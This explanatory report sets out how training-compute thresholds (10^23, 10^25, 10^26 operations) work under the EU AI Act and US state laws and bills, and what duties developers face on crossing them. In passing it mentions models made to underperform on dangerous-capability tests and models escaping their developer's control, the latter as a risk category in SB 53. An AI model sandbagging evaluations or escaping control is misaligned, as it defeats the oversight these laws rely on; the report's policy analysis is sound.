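# Training-compute thresholds in frontier AI regulation, and how developers prepare before a model crosses them

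## What a training-compute threshold is and why laws use one

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. Once training an AI model takes more operations than that, the developer has extra duties, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, or publishing an account of how it manages severe risks. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. The first such threshold to take effect was in a US executive order of October 2023.

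### Parameters, tokens and operations

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called an architecture. Training adjusts the parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Each token requires more arithmetic if the model has more parameters, so the total amount of computation grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters, the size of the data set in tokens, and the amount of computation.

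Developers have traditionally used most of their training compute for pre-training, one long run over a broad collection of data that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case the authors knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Partly for that reason, the paper advises regulators to count only pre-training, but legislators in the EU and California count the later stages too. The 1% figure describes how developers worked in 2024 and may not hold for a model whose developer relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

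The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format most AI chips use. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The thresholds for models concern only the total, so a thousand chips running for ten months count the same as ten thousand running for one month.

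| Total operations | One A100 at top speed | Rental cost of the final run | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | about 10 years | about $70,000 | EU test for whether a model is general-purpose at all |
| 10^25 | about 1,000 years | about $7 million | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | about 10,000 years | about $70 million | US executive order of 2023; California and New York |

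The times assume that the chip runs at its rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. The two larger costs are from Heim and Koessler, and the smallest is scaled down from them. Heim and Koessler assume that a newer Nvidia chip, the H100, costs $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. They also leave out staff and all computing beyond the final pre-training run, so their figures are closer to a minimum than to a full budget. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, which would cost $14 million at the same rate, but OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has said that developing it cost "much more" than $100 million.

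Higher thresholds cover fewer models. By July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations, and another 126 that may exceed that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Only models on the scale of GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reach 10^25. No known model had passed 10^26 when the Institute for Law and AI article appeared.

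### What crossing the line does in law

The simplest legal use of a threshold is as a definition. The text of California's SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Only the operation count determines which foundation models qualify, so a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is covered even if it is weaker than an exempt model trained with 9.9 × 10^25.

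Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless the developer shows otherwise. To rebut this presumption, the developer files its arguments together with its notification, and the Commission decides whether they are good enough (EY, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

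Legislators can also combine a compute threshold with a financial one. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. SB 53 instead applies a financial threshold to the company. Its heavier duties fall on frontier developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, while smaller firms that train a frontier model must produce a lighter transparency report.

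At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 could have met SB 1047's compute test but cost too little for the bill to cover it. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. A spending condition therefore exempts more models above the compute threshold as chips improve, while a revenue condition continues to cover a high-revenue company however cheap its training becomes.

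### The case for compute as a first filter

A regulator who wants to supervise dangerous models first has to identify them, and testing what each model can do is difficult, mostly for practical reasons. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes several. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer could not learn whether the law applied until it had paid for the training. There is no standard method, and two competent evaluators may disagree about the same model. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, is slow and expensive. Developers can train a model to do well on a known benchmark, or make it underperform on one that measures dangerous abilities. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities that a model has.

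Compute avoids most of these problems. An engineer can estimate the total from the architecture and the quantity of data before the run starts, and has to do so anyway to reserve chips. Afterwards, an outsider can check the figure against the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bill without seeing the model or its data. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, get a less capable model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. The California legislature appears to value these properties. Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

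Both works concede that the field has no standard way to count training compute, which qualifies the claim that it is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler reply that the details of the method are not critical because training compute grows about fourfold a year. That is fair for a regulator watching the whole industry, but for a developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the choice of method may decide whether the model crosses the EU threshold.

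A chain of correlations connects a model's training compute to the danger it poses. Researchers have found that loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, falls regularly as training compute increases, a relationship described by scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability at real tasks, but less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The correlation between ability and risk is weaker still, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler describe this chain and conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

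The last argument for a compute threshold is cost, and it may be the strongest politically. University groups and start-ups rarely have tens of millions of dollars for one training run, so a high threshold spares them without a special exemption. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, unless policymakers raise the threshold or add a financial condition.

Laws use training compute to select models for closer scrutiny, not to measure their risk. The Institute for Law and AI article calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the European Commission's guidelines describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws use compute mainly because it can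 easily, though imperfectly, identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

Heim and Koessler argue that because training compute is a rough measure of risk, crossing a threshold should trigger duties that are light and reversible, such as notification, evaluation and a few precautions that the developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. More burdensome restrictions should wait for the results of the evaluation. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, without assuming that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that size.

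On this view, a harmless model above the threshold is a tolerable error, since it only leads to some unneeded paperwork and testing. A dangerous model below the threshold is a much worse error, because it isn't selected for testing. Critics who point to capable small models are therefore attacking the weaker part of the case for thresholds.

### From Executive Order 14110 to SB 53

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models: their training plans, the security of the training process and of the model weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red-teaming. The Secretary was to define which models this covered and keep the definition up to date. Until then, an interim threshold of 10^26 operations applied. Models trained mainly on biological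 sequence data had a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, an early recognition that one number does not suit every kind of risk. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Its compute threshold remained in use because California's legislators had already borrowed it.

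State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), went well beyond reporting requirements. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A separate threshold would have applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

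Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to a threshold based on cost and computation. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

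Newsom's objection about small models is the serious one because, as noted above, a compute threshold does nothing about models that fall below it. His objection about context is weaker. The ban on release depended on an assessment of the particular model, and compute only determined which developers had to make one. The objection has some merit for the duties due before training, which would have applied based only on the model's training compute and cost.

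California enacted SB 53 exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and kept the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law's duties are mostly about transparency. In its findings, the legislature concedes roughly what Newsom had objected to in the earlier bill, that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and says that new legislation may then be necessary.

### When the number arrives first

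These laws can apply to a developer before training is complete, so one who starts to prepare only when the compute count passes the threshold may already be late. Executive Order 14110 covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. In the EU, notification may fall due before training is complete, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

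According to a recital of the AI Act, training takes considerable planning, including the upfront allocation of compute, so a provider can know before training ends whether its model will cross the threshold. This is right for a single large pre-training run. It is much less convincing for a model that finished pre-training at 8 × 10^25 operations and whose developer decides some months later to do another round of reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that round toward its 10^26 threshold, which nobody had a reason to plan for when the project began.

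A model can also go from just below a threshold to above it quickly. A cluster at the executive order's reporting size, 10^20 operations per second, would take a model from 9 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 28 hours at its theoretical maximum speed, and in a few days at realistic speeds. No company can design a set of dangerous-capability tests in that time, or rebuild access controls around weights that its engineers have been copying between machines for months. Some work can't be done afterwards at all. If nobody kept the logs of the earlier runs, the developer may be unable to establish when the model crossed the threshold, or whether it has.

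## What the EU AI Act requires at each threshold

A developer working out its duties under the EU AI Act has to check two training-compute thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The higher one is in Article 51 of the Act and is legally binding. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers and which the Commission can amend or withdraw on its own. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and has said it will base its enforcement on them. A developer who thinks the Commission has misread the Act can argue the point before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the only body that can interpret the Act authoritatively.

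### The 10^23 test

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no number, but a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. The Commission converted that into a compute figure of 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it takes to train such a model. It had proposed a lower figure in its 2025 consultation, but raised it because the example models below 10^23 FLOP were research projects by academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

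To meet the Commission's criterion, a model must exceed the compute threshold and must also be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. Computer code counts as text. The Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A chess program or a weather model therefore does not meet the criterion, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

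Now suppose a company spends 10^24 FLOP on a model that turns recorded speech into text. Its training compute is ten times the indicative figure and its output is text, so it meets both parts of the criterion. The European Commission nevertheless concludes that it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do well, because the definition in the Act still requires a wide range of tasks. A model trained with the same compute on a broad collection of text from the internet probably is one. The Commission gives the same answer as for transcription when a model only reads text aloud, writes music or enlarges images. (The image example is a little odd. A model that enlarges images has no need of a text prompt, so it is hard to see how it met the criterion to begin with.)

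A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is unusually broad and competent for its compute. This exception will probably matter more over time, as better training methods produce the same ability with less compute.

Developers do not have to notify the Commission when a model passes 10^23 FLOP; the notification requirement starts with the systemic-risk class. Each developer judges for itself whether its model is general-purpose, and a developer that considers its model too narrow to qualify would benefit from keeping the test results that show this. The judgement also affects the higher threshold, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. A pure transcription model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore stay out of the systemic-risk class.

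The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. A company can place a model on the market by offering it as a download, through an API (a connection through which other software uses the model) or in a chatbot. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from the places where its model may be distributed and used, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission considers that other company the provider.

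### The 10^25 presumption

The Act defines the high-impact capabilities behind Article 51 as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". That level keeps rising, and the Commission's guidelines say it expects the bar to move as capabilities increase, but the 10^25 FLOP presumption is a fixed number. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold as an outdated product of 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be on the scale of GPT-4 and far behind the leading systems, but the Act would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

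Article 51 as written also covers some models just below the compute threshold. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it performs as well as the best models available, it falls in the systemic-risk class without any decision by the Commission, because the condition is about capabilities and has no minimum amount of compute. But when the Commission issued the guidelines, it had yet to specify which tests and benchmarks would establish those capabilities. In the meantime, it reads the duty to notify as arising only from compute, or from a large enough modification of a model already in the class. The developer may therefore have the duties of the systemic-risk class with no specific event that makes this clear. It would be sensible to ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which encourages informal contact during training.

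### What each tier requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties for general-purpose models. Article 54 also requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, applies only to models with systemic risk.

| Duty | General-purpose, closed | General-purpose, open-source | Systemic risk, open or closed |
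|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
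| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process and data, computing resources and energy use, according to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines. The developer of a closed model therefore records its compute from the lower tier onwards, long before the model reaches 10^25 FLOP. If kept carefully, these records are the start of a compute ledger, though the lower tier counts fewer kinds of compute than the higher one.

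Companies that build on the model get a different document, which describes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, and what they need to integrate it. The developer has to supply this without waiting for a request and keep both documents up to date for as long as the model is in use.

The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. The training summary is the only lower-tier item the developer must publish, and it must follow the AI Office's template.

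A competent team that has the records can write a copyright policy or a technical file in weeks, but Article 55 requires work on the model itself. The developer must evaluate the model using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must run and document adversarial tests to find systemic risks. It must then reduce the risks it finds, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with either article.

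These obligations continue after release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the developer later does to the same model. Developers must assess risk throughout the lifecycle, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before important decisions. This broad notion of a "model" is the Commission's interpretation, as the Act does not define where one model ends and the next begins.

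### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts open releases from the documentation duties, on the theory that regulators and customers can inspect the weights and architecture themselves. Open weights reveal little about the training data or copyright, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

To count as open-source under the Act, a model must have a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly, and many models that their developers call "open" would not meet them. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a further licence once a user's product passes a certain number of monthly users. Developers may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public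 safety or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate.

The developer also can't make money from access to the model. The Commission counts it as monetisation if the model is available only on the developer's own website and that site shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless it is done solely for security and without commercial gain. The developer may still sell optional support.

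The open-source exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Suppose a developer outside the EU has released an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and further training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The developer must now meet the four duties of Article 55. It must also keep technical documentation, provide information to companies building on the model and appoint an EU representative, none of which it had to do before. A closed developer would already have the documentation. An open-source developer approaching 10^25 therefore has more to prepare, and it would be prudent to keep the technical file from the start, even though the law does not yet require one.

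### Designation below 10^25

The Commission may designate individual models on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. Under Recital 111 (in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act), these designations complement the thresholds, which should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

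When it designates a model, the Commission has to weigh the criteria in *Annex XIII* (Prighter), which include the model's size, data, compute, and kinds of input and output. For compute, it can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training instead of the developer's own count. It can also consider capability evaluations, the tools the model has access to and the number of users, according to the European Commission's general questions and answers. There is no scoring formula, and the recital calls for an overall assessment. This gives the Commission wide discretion and makes designation hard for a developer to predict.

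A widely used model might qualify under Article 51 even if its capabilities are some way behind those of the leading models, because the article refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to theirs. Developers of popular models therefore have reason to track their user numbers. A developer can estimate its compute a year ahead, but it may have little idea how many people will use the product.

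The two routes also differ in when the developer's duties start. When a model passes 10^25, it enters the class and the duties start immediately. After a designation, they start when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If a developer's model passes 10^25 and the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then count from the original crossing, and the Commission may also fine the developer.

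A developer designated under Annex XIII must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess the designation. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Even a developer that expects to succeed therefore needs the staff and budget to meet its Article 55 duties for at least six months.

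### Changing the 10^25 figure

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the article's thresholds, or add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which lets it change non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. The 10^25 threshold is therefore easier to change than most numbers in legislation, but harder to change than the 10^23 figure in the guidelines.

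The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could justify changing the threshold, possibly in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, so the threshold might be lowered if the aim is to cover models with that ability. If the aim is to cover only the leaders, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford 10^25 operations. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, so a higher threshold seems more likely than a lower one.

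The Commission has considered updating the compute threshold but has not done so, as far as its published texts show. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The same note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which leaves compute as the main practical test for now. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's online text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026 and still displayed unchanged in late November, gives the threshold as 10^25 with no amendment marked. The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines either.

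If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the level in California and New York, the presumption would no longer apply to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would still have the duties of Article 53, and the model could remain in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities or re-enter it by designation. The current threshold applies until an amendment takes effect, and a developer that delays its evaluations in the hope of a higher one is taking a risk with little to gain. Much of the evaluation work would also be useful under the American laws.

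### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. A developer that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says in its headline that "the grace period is over", but that does not apply to these older models.

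The Commission applies this later date to an older model throughout its lifecycle, and it takes a broad view of what counts as the same model. If a developer released a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP in June 2025 and trained it past 10^25 during 2026, the Commission would still consider it the same model. It therefore appears to keep the 2027 deadline, which a successor built from a new pre-training run would not get. The extra time could be very valuable to a developer, but it depends on guidelines that the Commission can change, and it ends in August 2027 in any case.

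The Commission also does not require developers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible, where information about the data no longer exists, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. In these cases, developers must disclose the gap and justify it in the copyright policy and the training summary.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, has caused some confusion about these dates because it postponed part of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or for assessing credit, now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement does not apply to the compute thresholds. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models have applied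 since August 2025 and the power to fine their providers since August 2026. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, also written after the Omnibus, still gives August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

### Enforcement and fines

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. If these fail, the Commission can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risks, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Recall is a real threat to a company that sells access through its own servers, but it is much less effective for open weights, which a developer cannot retrieve from the people who have downloaded them.

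On 29 August 2026, within a month of the Commission gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Some concerned safety, security and external evaluation, and went to developers including makers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers, must publish that summary, so a company far below 10^25 could also receive a request.

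The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion. For a start-up with €20 million, the €15 million maximum would be three quarters of a year's turnover. For some of the Act's other fines, small firms pay at most the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such rule.

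These are maximums. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response before deciding. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, denies the Commission access to a model for evaluation, or mishandles a request for information. Mishandling a request includes giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a developer that has lost its training logs and guesses at its compute in its answer could be fined for the guess, even if the model was below 10^25.

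## What US laws and bills require at each threshold

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set duties for developers according to training compute. No federal statute does. All three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create a similar national regime and displace at least part of the state laws. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a rival draft based on proposals that start at 10^25. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

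### California's two tiers

SB 53's lower tier covers every frontier developer, whatever its size. Its main requirement is that developers publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Many developers already publish a system card with each release, and a card that contains this information meets the requirement.

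A lower-tier developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. It may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it must tell those employees about their rights.

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can develop or evaluate the model does not count. A lower-tier developer that uses its model only internally therefore does not have to publish a transparency report, however capable the model is.

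The higher tier covers large frontier developers, those with group revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. They must also provide a way for safety staff to report concerns anonymously.

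In these duties, "catastrophic risk" means the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of the ways the law lists: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. The text of the law in AGORA requires both the scale of harm and one of these routes, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from autumn 2025, presents them as alternatives.

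The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report risks no fine under it. This makes the law weakest for companies that have only just reached 10^26. But an employee can sue a developer in either tier for retaliation and recover attorney's fees.

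### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois built on California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written in June 2026, describes the three laws' definitions and main duties as closely matching. The differences are mostly additions to California's law. New York and Illinois give developers less time to report an incident and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. They also require large frontier developers to keep filings about their ownership and business up to date with a state agency. Only Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

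| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| Main duties for all frontier developers | Transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Transparency report, incident reports | Transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
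| Added duties for large developers | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use | Safety framework, ownership filings | Safety framework, ownership filings, independent audits |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | 1 January 2027, unless the act sets another date |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

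SB 53 contains no start date, so it took effect on the 1 January after its enactment, which is California's default. The New York dates come from reports by Mondaq and WXXI News. The Illinois date is less certain. SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 and has since become law. Illinois bills that pass by the end of May normally take effect the following January, but a developer should check the signed act. A company with revenue near $500 million should also check how New York and Illinois word their revenue tests, since a small difference could decide its tier.

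New York's RAISE Act changed considerably through chapter amendments, which are changes the governor can negotiate when signing a bill, so many summaries describe a version that no longer applies. Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 explainer, written before the amendment, describes a law for developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. That version banned the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law replaces the spending test with a revenue test and sets much lower fines. Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison no longer lists the ban among the main requirements.

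A developer relying on the old description could overestimate or underestimate its duties. Suppose a start-up has spent $150 million on compute to train a model past 10^26 operations and has $80 million in annual revenue. The earlier bill would have made it a "large developer" with every duty in the act, but the amended law puts it in the lower tier. A profitable company that trained its model cheaply might wrongly conclude that the act does not apply to it.

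### How revenue alone can change the tier

In these state laws, training compute determines whether a developer has duties, and revenue determines how many it has. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and it is not training a larger one. A start-up whose model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties.

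Now suppose the start-up earns $300 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer, even if it has not trained anything in the meantime. SB 53 has no grace period for this, so on that day the company must have a published safety framework that covers its existing frontier models. It can wait until its next release to publish risk summaries, because the law requires them only for new or substantially modified models. The company could predict its change in status from its revenue forecast, probably by the autumn of 2027, but not from a compute ledger.

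An acquisition could have the same effect more suddenly. SB 53 adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. If a retailer with $5 billion in revenue bought the start-up in March, their combined revenue for the previous year would exceed $500 million, and the start-up would appear to move up a tier when the purchase closed. The retailer's revenue would count even if none of it came from AI. A minority investor's revenue would count only if the investor had control.

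The revenue test is easy to apply but a poor measure of a developer's ability to pay for safety work. An AI company could raise billions of dollars from investors and still stay in the lower tier because it sells very little. The FRONTIER Act would address this by also taking spending into account.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. His five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

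The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and most of California's definitions but divides developers into three tiers instead of two. As the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out, the upper two depend on revenue and on spending to develop AI, both added up over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
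|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A developer reaches a tier only if it meets both financial conditions, and it then has the duties of that tier and every tier below it. The revenue condition for the middle tier is low, about $17 million a year, so spending will usually determine whether a developer reaches it. The bill counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Spending more on security to prepare for the rules therefore moves a developer slightly closer to the next tier, although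 the effect would be tiny compared with that of spending on chips.

The bill does not exempt small developers, whereas the June draft would have exempted every developer with $50 million or less in revenue. Even a non-profit with no revenue would have to publish a transparency report for a model above 10^26. It would face the same maximum fine as a large company, $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

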